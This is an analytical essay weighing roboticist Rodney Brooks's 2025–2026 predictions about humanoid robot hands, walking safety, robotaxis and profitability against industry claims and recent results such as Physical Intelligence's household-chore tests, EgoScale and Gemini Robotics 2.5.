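# Rodney Brooks's 2025–2026 predictions on humanoid robots, robot hands and robotaxis

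## What Rodney Brooks predicted, and which promises he was answering

Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who directed the AI Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He has graded them every New Year's Day since in a public post he calls his Scorecard. In 2025 he added five predictions for the ten years from 2026 through 2035. One is about humanoid robots, which today usually have two legs, two arms and hands. Brooks expects their hands to remain far worse than human hands and their walking to remain dangerous to anyone nearby. In another, he expects the survival of driverless taxis in the United States to depend on two companies, Waymo and Zoox.

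Brooks's MIT group started building a humanoid named Cog in 1992. In 2008 he founded Rethink Robotics, which delivered thousands of Baxter and Sawyer robots to factories between 2012 and 2018, as he recounts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026). The robots had arms and an upper body but no legs. One Sawyer in an Oregon factory had run for 35,236 hours when its owners shut it down in late 2025. Brooks also reprints a slide from his 1998 talks and says today's humanoid companies use pretty much the same sales pitch. Anthony Jules, who co-founded Brooks's current company with him, says in Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* that the present craze is "kind of his fault", meaning Brooks's.

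Brooks has a commercial stake in the argument through his current company, Robust.AI, where he is chief technology officer. It sells a wheeled warehouse robot called Carter and had deployed its hundredth unit by the time of Heater's *Rodney Brooks on the Realities of Deploying Robots*. Wheeled robots and humanoids compete for the same investors. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, an essay of September 2025, Brooks describes pitching to venture capitalists who asked why anyone would build such a robot when two-legged ones were going to take over most human jobs in two years. His forecast that successful humanoids will end up on wheels is therefore also a forecast that the market will move toward something like his own product. That is a reason to examine his arguments rather than rely on his authority, though it doesn't make him wrong.

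Critics can point to iRobot as well. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*, puts the company's bankruptcy in the same headline as Brooks's dismissal of Elon Musk's humanoid plans. The bankruptcy seems weak evidence on whether a robot hand can find a key in a bag. The 55 million cleaning robots that Brooks credits to one of his companies are probably better evidence that he knows real homes. His temperament is a more serious reason for caution. Brooks has long described his method as looking for "some common thing that they're all assuming implicitly" and then negating it, and Fernholz opens *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics* with that line. Someone who works that way will make sceptical forecasts about any popular technology, whether or not it deserves them.

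### How the Scorecard works

Brooks gave each of his 2018 predictions one or more of three labels. NET ("no earlier than") means the event will not happen before the given year, and BY means it will have happened by the given year. NIML ("not in my lifetime") means it will not happen before 2050, when Brooks will have just turned 95. As each year passes, he colours the date to show whether the prediction was accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. He has not changed the original wording, dates or comments since 2018, so anyone can check his grades against them.

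A NET ("no earlier than") prediction fails only if the event happens before the date, while a BY prediction fails if it happens later or never. Slow progress therefore can't prove a forecaster wrong on NET dates, and a long run of correct ones shows less foresight than it seems to. Brooks is aware of this. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he writes that he expects to check off two remaining NET predictions about Mars as "not wrong", though he now thinks them wildly optimistic. In practice he treats many NET dates as rough estimates and scolds himself when they pass and the event hasn't happened. After eight years, he judges that the list held up pretty well but was "a little too optimistic" overall.

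In January 2025 Brooks added a fourth grade, "hemming and hawing", for technologies that seem to have arrived before his predicted date but differ from what their makers promised, usually because people are helping out of sight (Brooks 2025). His standard example is Waymo, whose cars have no driver on board but can get advice from a remote person. The distinction is fair, but it gives Brooks, who both makes and grades the predictions, some discretion over what counts as a miss. Humanoids that rely on remote operators will raise the same question.

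### What he added, and when

The January 2025 Scorecard contained no new dated row on humanoids. Brooks promised new predictions in a year's time, covering 1 January 2026 to 1 January 2036. In the meantime, he wrote that humanoids would not be taking people's jobs anytime soon, "and by that I mean not for decades". He also described a cocktail party in March 2023 where he saw a waiter staring open-mouthed at a humanoid bartender. She said "Thank God" when he told her that a person was controlling it from elsewhere (teleoperation).

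Brooks posted the new set of predictions on the social network Bluesky on 26 March 2025, nine months ahead of schedule, and repeated it about three weeks later on his blog, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. On humanoid robots, he wrote, "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." Dexterity here means skill at grasping, turning and using objects, and "deployable" means reliable enough to put in a product. He also predicted that walking humanoids will remain "too unsafe to be in close proximity to real humans" unless someone invents new types of mechanical systems for them.

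Brooks says two companies will determine whether self-driving cars succeed or are abandoned in the US: Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, and Amazon's Zoox. "No one else matters," he adds. He thinks the number to watch is how often humans have to intervene, because that decides whether the business can make money. He does not predict that either company will succeed. If both fail, he expects the whole US effort to come to a halt.

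The other three predictions are that the successful quantum computers will simulate physical systems directly, that no clear replacement for today's artificial neurons will have won out by 2036, and that useful language models will be able to trace their outputs to their data and will operate under heavy controls.

None of the five predictions has a milestone within the decade. When Brooks added them to the Scorecard in January 2026, he said they were "without specific dates" and concerned whether certain things would happen in the period, not when. By July he was calling them "directional". They are less specific than the predictions he had promised a year earlier, which were meant to replenish the checkable dates his 2018 list was running out of.

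The humanoid prediction is even looser. Brooks gives no measure of "pathetic", and he notes that dexterity could be far better than that of robots now in use and still deserve the word, so hands "may improve markedly" by 2036 without proving him wrong. The half about walking allows for a safe walking robot if it is built on a new mechanism. The phrase "beyond 2036" also seems to conflict with the blog post's introduction, where Brooks says that none of the five predictions covers what happens after the ten years are up.

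Brooks's September 2025 essay makes a prediction that is easier to test. He says the first profitable deployment of humanoid robots "even with minimal dexterity" is more than ten years away, based on his own rule about how long robots take to get from laboratory to market. That means late 2035 at the earliest, within months of the end of the window he had set in March. A single humanoid business that turned a profit in 2031 on work needing even modest hand skills would refute the prediction, with no dispute over wording. Brooks calls his own Baxter and Sawyer robots humanoids and says they did real work in factories, so he presumably means only the current kind, sold on the promise of doing human manual work with human-like hands.

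In the same essay, he makes the walking prediction easier to test by tying it to certification, which is a matter of public fact, rather than to a judgment that the robots are "too unsafe". He writes that humanoids will not be certified for zones shared with people until someone comes up with a much safer two-legged machine.

The essay closes with a forecast for the next fifteen years, to about 2040. Brooks expects plenty of robots still called humanoids, but with wheels instead of feet, one to three arms, and often two-fingered grippers or suction cups instead of hands. Some will have eyes in their hands. He thinks most of the early companies will not survive. This forecast affects how all the others are graded, because it commits him in advance to counting a wheeled machine with grippers as a point in his favour, whatever its maker calls it.

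The table sets these statements beside the rows of 2018 that bear most closely on humanoids.

| Published | Forecast | Date attached |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 |
| January 2018 | A robot that can get around almost any US home, steps and clutter included | Lab demonstration NET 2026; expensive product NET 2030; affordable product NET 2035 |
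| January 2018 | A robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | NET 2028 |
| January 2025 | Humanoids will not take people's jobs | None; "not for decades" |
| March 2025 | Deployable dexterity stays far below human hands | Direction only, through 2035 ("beyond 2036") |
| March 2025 | Walking humanoids stay unsafe near people, barring new mechanisms | Direction only, through 2035 |
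| March 2025 | Waymo and Zoox alone decide the fate of US self-driving cars | Direction only, through 2035 |
| September 2025 | First profitable humanoid deployment, even with minimal dexterity | More than ten years off, so after September 2035 |
| September 2025 | Many "humanoids" with wheels and non-human hands | Within fifteen years, so by about 2040 |

### Two dates for the same hands

The first and fifth rows of the table are predictions Brooks made seven years apart about nearly the same thing. In 2018 he expected dexterous hands to become generally available no earlier than 2030 and by 2040, adding "I hope!" after the second date. In 2025 he expected usable dexterity to remain pathetic beyond 2036. If "dexterous" in the 2018 prediction means close to human, the new prediction rules out 2030 to 2036, leaving only the four years from 2037 to 2040 for such hands to become generally available.

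That would be an abrupt change in a field where, by Brooks's account, widely deployed robot hands had not improved in the forty years before 2018 and jointed hands have improved only very slowly since. One of the two predictions is probably wrong, and the 2040 date looks like the weaker one. It is also one of the few predictions on his robotics list that could prove too hopeful. Both could still come true, since a hand good enough to sell widely in 2033 might still be poor compared with a human one. But together they would then predict rather little, and Brooks has not said which reading he intends.

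The 2018 row remains open. In July 2026 Brooks cut the long tables in his yearly posts down to just the predictions and their dates. He also graded seven predictions early, including one on physical help for the elderly. He marked that one correct about 18 months before 2028, reasoning that nobody has a solid demonstration of even one such task. Nineteen predictions are left, five of them marked NIML ("not in my lifetime"). He will mention the remaining nineteen as their dates come up, and will review the five newer predictions every January until 2037, a year longer than he had said in the January Scorecard.

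### The promises on the other side

Brooks wrote his humanoid predictions in response to particular claims, and in September 2025 he quoted two of them. In the first, the chief executive of Figure, a humanoid robot company, said the world could have either "millions of different types of robots", each for its own task, or "one humanoid robot with a general interface, serving millions of tasks". The executive's published plan is to build a complete humanoid, get it to manipulate things as people do, and then put it into the labour force.

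Humanoid robots are attractive because factories, kitchens and hospitals already fit the human body, so a machine that could stand in for a person would spare its buyers the cost of rearranging the work. Brooks accepts this logic and says it is why hands matter so much. A robot that can replace a worker without any change to the job has to handle objects about as well as the worker does. He notes that the builders agree with him on this, but they disagree about when robots will manage it. Brooks calls the belief that it will happen at any time within decades "pure fantasy thinking". His own forecast for 2040 is many robots of different forms, built for different specialized jobs but all still called humanoids, which is close to the option that Figure's chief executive wants to avoid.

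The second claim is Musk's, that Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus could bring in $30 trillion in revenue. According to eWeek's *Elon Musk Predicts $30 Trillion From Tesla's Robots, Calls AI 'Supersonic Tsunami'* (2025), Musk was speaking at a Tesla owners' event in July 2025 and began with the word "hypothetically". He multiplied a billion robots a year by a price of around $30,000 each. He gave no year, and the number was more an illustration of how large the market might be than a forecast. Brooks quotes it without the arithmetic, and his version makes it sound firmer than it was.

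Musk has since given dates. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Reveals When Tesla Will Sell an Item* reports that at Davos in January 2026 he said Tesla planned to sell Optimus to the public by the end of 2027, when it would be safe, reliable and able to do any task. In May he told Forbes that there would be at least 100 million humanoids in the world within five years, and perhaps a billion. EconoTimes' *Musk Sees 100 Million Humanoid Robots by 2031* (2026) compares this with a count by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan of 36,000 sold in the first half of 2026, only 6,000 of them full-size machines of the kind Musk has in mind. At that rate, about 360,000 would be sold in five years. Sales will presumably grow, but to reach 100 million they would have to average nearly 300 times the present rate.

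Other companies have aimed to put humanoids in homes. Brett Adcock, Figure's founder, said in 2025 that humanoids were "single-digit years away" from doing useful work in homes, according to OODA Loop's *Figure AI founder Brett Adcock says there will soon be as many*. 1X, which makes a home humanoid called NEO, opened a California factory with a target of 10,000 robots in its first year and more than 100,000 a year by the end of 2027, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*.

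The boldest claim about homes is that 10% of US households will have humanoids by 2030, which Brooks attributes only to "a CEO of a humanoid robot company". With roughly 130 million households in the country, that means about 13 million robots, which a factory making 100,000 a year would need 130 years to build. Brooks objects that no technology has ever spread at close to that rate, and that the promised pace is many orders of magnitude faster than that of computers or mobile phones. He offers no adoption figures, and "many orders of magnitude" is surely too strong, but the factory arithmetic is enough to support his objection.

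Some people in the industry agree more with Brooks than with Musk. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Brooks quotes, several founders at a humanoid robotics event in late 2025 tried to lower expectations. Kaan Dogrusoz, a former Apple engineer who runs Weave Robotics, said there that humanoids were the right idea but the technology was not ready. He compared them to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer of the 1990s.

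## Whether robot hands will learn human dexterity

Most humanoid companies hope to get dexterity from end-to-end learning, which means training one network to go from raw input to final output with few hand-built steps in between. They record people doing chores, train a network on the recordings, and expect the robot to become skilled. The same method transformed speech recognition, image labelling and text generation, so the companies have some reason for hope. In his September 2025 essay, Brooks argues that they misunderstand why it worked in those fields.

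### What engineers did before the learning started

According to Brooks, people had already shaped the data in all three fields. Before a speech system learns from a microphone's signal, engineers cut the signal into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands. A camera delivers its pixels in one long line, and programmers put them back into a grid so that neighbouring pixels are next to each other. They then use convolution, a network design that detects the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, so that a cat can be recognised wherever it appears. Kunihiko Fukushima based an early version on studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. For language models, a program breaks text into tokens, which are words and pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 50,000 for English. It then converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers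 (12,288 in GPT-3) that places words with similar uses close together.

Much of this groundwork came from older technology for sending speech, pictures and writing to people elsewhere. Telephone engineers, for example, had to work out which parts of a voice a distant listener needs to understand it. Brooks says nobody has developed a comparable way to record a touch, store it, send it and play it back to someone else. He thinks trying to teach dexterity without one is "probably dumb".

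Brooks's evidence that touch matters comes from research on people. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensitive pressure receptors, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Muscles and tendons also sense stretch and force. Roland Johansson's touch research laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she took four times as long. She failed many times to get a match out of the box, couldn't pick up one that had fallen on the table, and fumbled the next one into position before lighting it.

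Brooks concludes that companies training on video are collecting the wrong data, because video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press or what they feel. He prefers an experiment from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand attached about 10 centimetres from their own hand and moves its fingers by moving their own. The robot hand has touch sensors and the wearer feels some of the force at the joints, so the recording links movement with contact. Brooks says even this approach is far from capturing everything a human hand does.

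Brooks also thinks the companies are training their networks to learn the wrong thing. The networks learn what roboticists call a policy, a rule that maps current sensor readings directly to the robot's next action. He suggests that people often have a plan for handling an object and use touch to adjust the plan as they go.

Brooks made this point tentatively in the essay, drawing on personal experience and some of the touch research. By January 2026 he was "confident" that he was right about both the data and what is learned, at least for the next ten years. He also argued that learning may be the wrong approach altogether, but said this argument might not hold up. When a reader of the essay asked which kind of training would win, Brooks answered that steam engines never had to learn to move, because people designed them.

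### The companies' case for video

Figure draws the opposite lesson from the same history. Huge datasets made modern vision and language models possible, but robotics has no "YouTube for robot behaviors", as Figure put it in *Project Go-Big* in September 2025. Figure expects everyday first-person video to be useful for training humanoids because their viewpoint and joints are roughly like a person's. To collect the video, it made a deal with Brookfield, a property company that owns more than 100,000 homes. Tesla took a similar approach. According to a news report that Brooks quotes, it was moving away from motion-capture suits and teleoperation. Its workers now wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts and pick things up.

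Figure's first result from human video alone was in navigation. Its robot could find its way through cluttered rooms on commands such as "go to the fridge". A camera records most of the information needed to cross a room, so this result doesn't address Brooks's objection that cameras miss information when someone picks something up.

Better evidence came in February 2026 from *EgoScale*, which trained a model first on first-person human video and then on a small amount of matched human and robot data. The model then controlled a robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom, or independent joint movements. Its average success rate was 54% higher than without the first stage of training. On the project's page, NVIDIA reports that as the training video increased from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, the model's error on human data it hadn't seen fell in an almost perfectly straight line against the logarithm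 of the hours, and the robot's scores rose steadily.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that video is simply the wrong data. If video lacked everything that matters, twenty times as much shouldn't have kept making a jointed hand better at real tasks. But the improvement is logarithmic. Each doubling of the hours reduces error by the same amount, so repeating the gain made between 1,000 and 20,000 hours would require a total of 400,000 hours.

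Human video also doesn't seem to work well alone. Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose models for robots, found that its models came to represent human and robot data in similar ways only as it increased the amount and variety of robot data. Robot data does help. According to Figure's account, reposted by Longport, when the company increased the training data for its robots that turn and scan parcels from 10 to 60 hours, the time per parcel fell from 6.34 to 4.31 seconds and successful scans rose from 88.2% to 94.4%.

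### Whether robots need touch because people do

Johansson's test doesn't show that a machine that never had a sense of touch must fail, because it tested a person who suddenly lost a sense she had relied on all her life. A robotics researcher commenting under Brooks's essay noted that the woman in the video needed only about 20 seconds to find a way of doing without her fingertips, and expected that with more practice she would do about as well without them as with them. The researcher's own group has built robot hands that handle objects robustly without sensors, because the soft material gives way and adapts to what it holds. The researcher still agreed with Brooks's overall conclusion about humanoids.

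Another reader brought up a woman born without a sense of touch who manages daily life and a job. Brooks replied that she is a law clerk, and that her dexterity in the videos he had checked is very different from most people's. He said no system without touch can reach into a bag it can't see into, tell the objects apart and pull out the right one, as he and many factory workers do all the time. This is a good answer, because a company that promises to replace any manual worker has to match ordinary hands.

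A reader suggested that infrared, ultrasound and other sensors might stand in for touch. Brooks replied that he wasn't arguing against that, only saying that ordinary colour cameras would not be enough, despite what Tesla and Figure had promised. This part of his argument therefore doesn't apply to a company that adds other sensors.

Language models weaken Brooks's case somewhat because, as he concedes, they became fluent with none of the real-world experience that everyone had thought necessary, and robot hands might turn out the same way. But the comparison is limited, because text is a complete record of what a language model has to produce, whereas a video of a hand doesn't record the forces. Whether robots can learn dexterity from video therefore depends largely on how much of that missing information can be recovered from the images.

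### Fifteen chores and who has done them

Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks at Robust.AI, published a set of challenges in September 2025 that turned out to be a good test of robot dexterity. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* has five events, each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task. Brooks cited the list in his essay as things any eight-year-old can do. Holson chose tasks he thought were beyond the methods of the time, which had no sense of touch, no force feedback at the wrists, little control of individual fingers and a precision of perhaps 1 to 3 centimetres. To win, a team had to post an uncut video, at normal speed, of a general-purpose robot doing the task by itself in no more than ten times Holson's own time.

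He expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. Physical Intelligence completed most of the list within about three months, as described in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). The company fine-tuned its existing model by training it further on each task, using under nine hours of new data for most of them.

The table shows who has done which tasks, and its last column lists those that Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, still counted as open in early 2026. The times for Robot Era, a Chinese company, come from Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics*. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reported the same three wins in April.

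| Event | Physical Intelligence, December 2025 | Other teams | Open in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Self-closing door, pulled open (gold) | Round-knob door, pushed open (bronze): IHMC Robotics, 18 seconds | Self-closing door, pushed open (silver) |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt (bronze); turn a sock inside out (silver) | Sock: Robot Era, 1 min 4 s | Hang a dress shirt and button it (gold) |
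| Tools | Clean a window (bronze); make a peanut butter sandwich (silver); use a key picked up from a table (gold) | Key: Robot Era, 49 seconds | Use a key dropped into the hand, without the other hand |
| Fingertips | Use a dog poop bag (silver) | Roll matched socks (bronze): Sunday Robotics; peel an orange by hand (gold): Robot Era, 1 min 47 s | Peel an orange without a tool (gold) |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter (bronze); clean peanut butter off the gripper (silver); wash a greasy pan (gold) | | |

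Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* credits Physical Intelligence with eleven of the fifteen. That total seems to include peeling an orange, which the company doesn't count because its robot used a metal tool and the rules forbid tools.

On average, the robot succeeded in 52% of its attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. Physical Intelligence doesn't say how many trials it ran, so it's hard to know how reliable those figures are. The company also fine-tuned a standard vision-language model with no earlier robot training, which never succeeded and averaged 9% progress. According to Machine Heart, the company's robot took 66 seconds on the task with a key and 2 minutes 46 seconds on the one with an orange.

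Holson had thought that spreading peanut butter would need force feedback and that handling a key would need a many-fingered hand. Physical Intelligence did both tasks with cameras and pincer grippers. "I was wrong on all those counts," he wrote, in a passage that the newsletter *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* reprints. He told Scientific American that a camera on the robot's wrist shows the rubber on the fingers bending, or the knife pressing down and crushing the bread, and the model infers the force from those images.

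This is the most damaging result so far for Brooks's argument. He had written that visual data "alone can't possibly be enough" to infer how to be dexterous, but it was enough about half the time on ten household tasks. The result supports Tesla's and Figure's approach less than it might seem, because Physical Intelligence's robot learned these tasks from people teleoperating it hundreds of times while a camera filmed its fingers. A video of a human hand folding a shirt includes no wrist-camera view and shows no rubber fingertips.

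Holson's list also omits the example Brooks presents as his clearest, finding an object in a bag by feel. In some of the cleaning tasks, the robot may have made the motions without actually cleaning. Several commenters complained that a robot could pass by waving a sponge around, so Holson's second list includes cleaning up a ketchup spill without leaving any residue.

### Companies have started adding touch

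Brooks wrote that Figure and Tesla explicitly claimed to be collecting only visual data. This wasn't quite right about Figure even then. In June 2025, Figure's *Scaling Helix* described feeding force readings into the company's model as a stand-in for touch when its robots handled parcels. In October, a few weeks after Brooks's essay, Figure introduced a new robot, Figure 03, with a camera in each palm and a sensor in each fingertip that the company says can detect three grams. Figure designed the sensor itself after finding that the ones on the market couldn't withstand real use.

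In January 2026, Figure released videos with *Introducing Helix 02* that showed its robot unscrewing a bottle cap, taking a single pill out of an organizer, pushing exactly 5 millilitres from a syringe and picking metal parts out of a jumbled box. Figure said these were its first demonstrations of learned skills that depend on touch and palm cameras. It published no success rates or trial counts.

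Other work suggests that touch helps. The blog post *dexterous feedback* cites studies in which robots with touch succeeded far more often at swiping credit cards and plugging in flash drives than robots without it. Aaron Parness of Amazon, which has built a warehouse robot with a sense of touch, calls the typical robot "numb and dumb".

Recording touch may also be easier than Brooks supposed. MIT's *finger shaped sensor enables more dexterous robots* describes a flexible finger with a camera inside that films how the finger deforms against an object. This turns touch into images, which engineers have decades of experience preparing for neural networks. They still have no good way to reproduce the sensations for a person operating the robot.

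All this supports Brooks's view of what dexterity requires but weakens his complaint that the companies ignore it. It doesn't refute his forecast, because a robot with touch sensors still needs data to learn from. Video of people doesn't record touch, so the data has to come from robots. Companies have to produce it themselves because, as a Physical Intelligence researcher says in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, the internet has no free supply of robot actions.

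Brooks's complaint that robots are learning the wrong thing also applies less well than it did. In Helix 02, one part plans a sequence of steps, such as carrying the bowls to the counter, and a faster part sets the position of every joint 200 times a second. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence gave its models long- and short-term memory for tasks lasting more than ten minutes. Neither system simply maps present sensation to the next movement. But Brooks presumably meant finer planning than carrying bowls requires, such as ordering the small finger movements that turn a match the right way round, and it's less clear that anyone has taught a robot to plan at that level.

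### From the laboratory to daily use

The hands on robots in commercial use look much as they did decades ago. The most common type is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. The German firm Schunk sells more than 1,000 versions of it. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong, robust and long-lasting enough for real industrial use.

That is why his prediction is much safer with the word "deployable" in it. A robot that succeeds 52% of the time would complete two chores in a row only about one time in four. Holson warns that Physical Intelligence's results might not hold up with a different table, lighting or sock, and that each step toward generality takes about ten times as much data. Scientific American quotes Brooks making a similar point after a humanoid beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026. He said that seeing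 a robot perform well at one thing "fools us" into assuming it has a person's general competence. In August, Nature's *'Robot Olympics' reveal humanoids' rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reported that humanoids broke records in sprints but struggled to hammer nails.

Still, Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six, which would allow them by about 2032, well within Brooks's decade. He says today's robots have "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer", and robots with those abilities might be worth paying for in some jobs. Figure's robots sorted about 50,000 packages in a livestream of nearly 40 hours, according to TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*, though the demo covered only one narrow task.

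### How good a "pathetic" hand can be

In his January 2026 Scorecard, Brooks conceded that one kind of robot hand has improved a lot since 2018. Suction grippers now pick items from jumbled piles much better than any jointed hand. The plastic cup bends to fit the object and suction holds it, so the robot needs little fine control, and he accepts that a network might learn the job from visual data alone. This concession may go further than he intended, because Physical Intelligence's robot also had a soft contact surface and a camera watching it, and those were enough for it to handle a key and a greasy pan.

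Brooks draws a different lesson from suction cups, that special-purpose hands may win. He imagines separate grippers for fruit, clothing and small mechanical parts, and a machine built to lift and move frail people. Learning methods, he wrote, have "failed to accelerate performance" in jointed hands, among which he includes ordinary pincer grippers. He published that ten days after Physical Intelligence posted its results from a learned model controlling pincer grippers. Because he counts those grippers as jointed hands, the results are evidence against his claim. *EgoScale* added more evidence in February, with a 22-jointed hand.

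Brooks allows for marked improvement that still counts as pathetic, so even a very good robot might not prove him wrong. Suppose that in 2034 a company sells a robot that does all fifteen of Holson's chores, 19 times out of 20, at half the speed of a person. That would be astonishing by today's standards. Brooks could still call it pathetic if it couldn't find a key in a bag, and a critic could just as fairly call his prediction wrong, because nothing he has written would settle which of them was right.

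If special-purpose grippers dominate the market, human-like hands might stay poor because nobody is paying to improve them. Brooks's prediction would then come true without showing whether he was right about touch.

Brooks has already described a better test, in his reply about the woman born without touch. The test is whether a robot on sale can reach into a bag it can't see into, tell the objects apart and pull out the right one. He would need to add a success rate and a time limit. He has been inconsistent about the time limit, telling one reader that humanoids have to match human speed and another that he wasn't arguing about speed at all.

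## Whether walking humanoids will be safe near people and do paid work

Brooks also thinks full-size walking robots are dangerous to stand beside because of how they keep their balance, and that only a new kind of mechanism will fix this. He advises people to stay at least three metres from one that is walking. He was once too close to Digit, Agility Robotics' two-legged robot, when it fell, and he hasn't dared go near a walking one since.

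### What happens when a humanoid falls

Human legs are springy because their tendons store energy in one step and return it in the next. Researchers have built mechanical legs that walk down a gentle slope with no motors. Today's humanoids are stiff, and powerful electric motors keep them upright. Brooks says most of them use a version of zero-moment-point control, a method more than fifty years old. The zero-moment point is the spot on the ground where the robot's weight and motion produce no tipping force. The robot stays up as long as that spot is under its feet, so sensors in the soles measure the forces and the motors adjust the body to keep it there. The companies reveal little about their methods, but Brooks thinks they have added reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), which has made falls rarer.

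When the robot starts to tip, the motors put a lot of energy into its legs. If it recovers, the legs release that energy by pushing against the ground over the next few hundred milliseconds. If it falls, the legs may have nothing to push against, and they swing fast into whatever is nearby.

Industrial robots must have a red stop button that turns off the motors, but pressing one on a balancing robot would make it fall over. Brooks's company Rethink Robotics had a milder form of this problem with its Baxter robot, whose arms could drop on a person when someone pressed the button. The company's engineers designed a circuit that used the current from the unpowered motors as a brake, so the arms couldn't drop quickly. Brooks thinks something similar might work for falling humanoids, but says somebody still has to invent it.

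Brooks has walked within centimetres of half-size humanoids and felt quite safe. He warns against assuming that bigger ones will be nearly as harmless. Doubling every length of a robot multiplies its mass by eight (2³), and he says the motors must then supply eight times as much energy. The energy could be higher still, because the strength of a leg depends on its cross-section, which grows only fourfold, so the larger robot may need proportionally thicker legs, which add more mass.

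Eight is the right factor for a leg swinging at the same speed, but it is too low for the fall itself, which Brooks doesn't work out. The energy of a fall is mass × gravity × the height the centre of mass drops. Doubling the robot's size multiplies the mass by eight and the drop by two, so the energy rises sixteenfold. Suppose a robot is 90 centimetres tall and weighs 9 kilograms, with its centre of mass halfway up. Toppling over releases about 40 joules. The same design at 1.8 metres would weigh 72 kilograms and release about 635. (In his January Scorecard, Brooks wrote that the danger grows with the cube of the robot's weight. This is presumably a slip, since in his own argument it grows with the cube of the height.)

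Manufacturers can avoid some of this by making robots lighter, and Brooks believes many are doing so for this reason. But light robots can't carry much or support an elderly person getting out of bed, even though care at home is one of the main arguments for giving a robot a human shape. Sales seem to reflect the same trade-off, since most of the humanoids sold in the first half of 2026 were smaller than full size.

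### Fences and standards

A commenter who appeared to work for Agility replied under Brooks's September 2025 essay that older versions of Digit had fibreglass springs, while newer ones get their springiness from how their motors are controlled. This answers part of Brooks's complaint about stiff legs, but the newer legs presumably stop being springy when the robot loses power.

The commenter mainly argued that humanoids can work before they are safe to stand beside, because factories already accept workcells, which physically separate robots from people. Agility had a 24-month roadmap to a robot that could work among people in industry, outside a workcell, which the commenter called conservative. Brooks replied, "All future timelines are conservative until they are not." Counted from the essay, the 24 months would end in about September 2027.

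If Agility succeeds with roughly the present kind of legs, it will refute Brooks's walking prediction more than eight years before the decade ends. If it needs a new mechanism, the prediction could still hold. Meanwhile, having to fence off a humanoid weakens the case for buying one. Brooks asks why anyone who has to keep people out of an area wouldn't use a special-purpose machine there.

The rules for using balancing robots near people are unfinished. When members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) proposed a standard for these robots, no existing ISO standard covered them. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, the industrial robot standards don't address the risks of moving around, and another robot standard doesn't apply to industrial settings. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was a working draft in June 2025, according to ISO's listing. By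 mid-2026 it had advanced one stage, to a committee draft. ISO's committee was reviewing that draft, and national standards bodies still had to vote on it afterward. DIN, the German standards body, dates the start of work on a European version to January 2026.

A published standard would give certifiers definite requirements to test against and make Brooks's claim about certification easier to grade. It would cover industrial use, not homes. Brooks points out that safety approval is already very hard to get for wheeled robots, which don't fall over when they lose power. He sells wheeled robots, so he has experience with the approval process but also a commercial interest in the comparison.

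### The ten-year rule

Brooks's forecast that humanoids will take more than ten years to become profitable comes from what he calls his third law of robotics. As Brooks (2025) states it in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration to become cheap and work 99.9% of the time. Each additional nine of reliability takes another ten years, so reaching 99.99% takes at least twenty.

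These percentages matter because robots repeat the same task so often. A robot that picks up one part every ten seconds makes 2,880 picks in an eight-hour shift. The table shows how many of those picks would fail, and how many robots one person could look after if each failure took a minute to fix and never held up anything else.

| Success rate | Failures per shift | Robots one person could look after | Years after the demonstration, by Brooks's rule |
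|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 115 | 4 | |
| 99% | 29 | 17 | |
| 99.9% | 3 | 170 | 10 or more |
| 99.99% | 0.3 | 1,700 | 20 or more |

The first row matches the best recent result from a working factory. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest model for controlling robots, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. The company tested it with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik on working car production lines in Hungary and Germany. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 picked metal brackets from bins of loose parts in the order the line needed them and put them into sorted containers. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, using one model to keep track of the job and another to move its arms and hands.

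Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long they took or the pace of the line. If the 96% refers to single brackets, the robot would have to fail 40 times less often to reach Brooks's standard. The same model outperformed the earlier one on some laboratory tasks, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The success rate rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. All of these numbers are consistent with Brooks's rule, which is about how long the last few per cent take.

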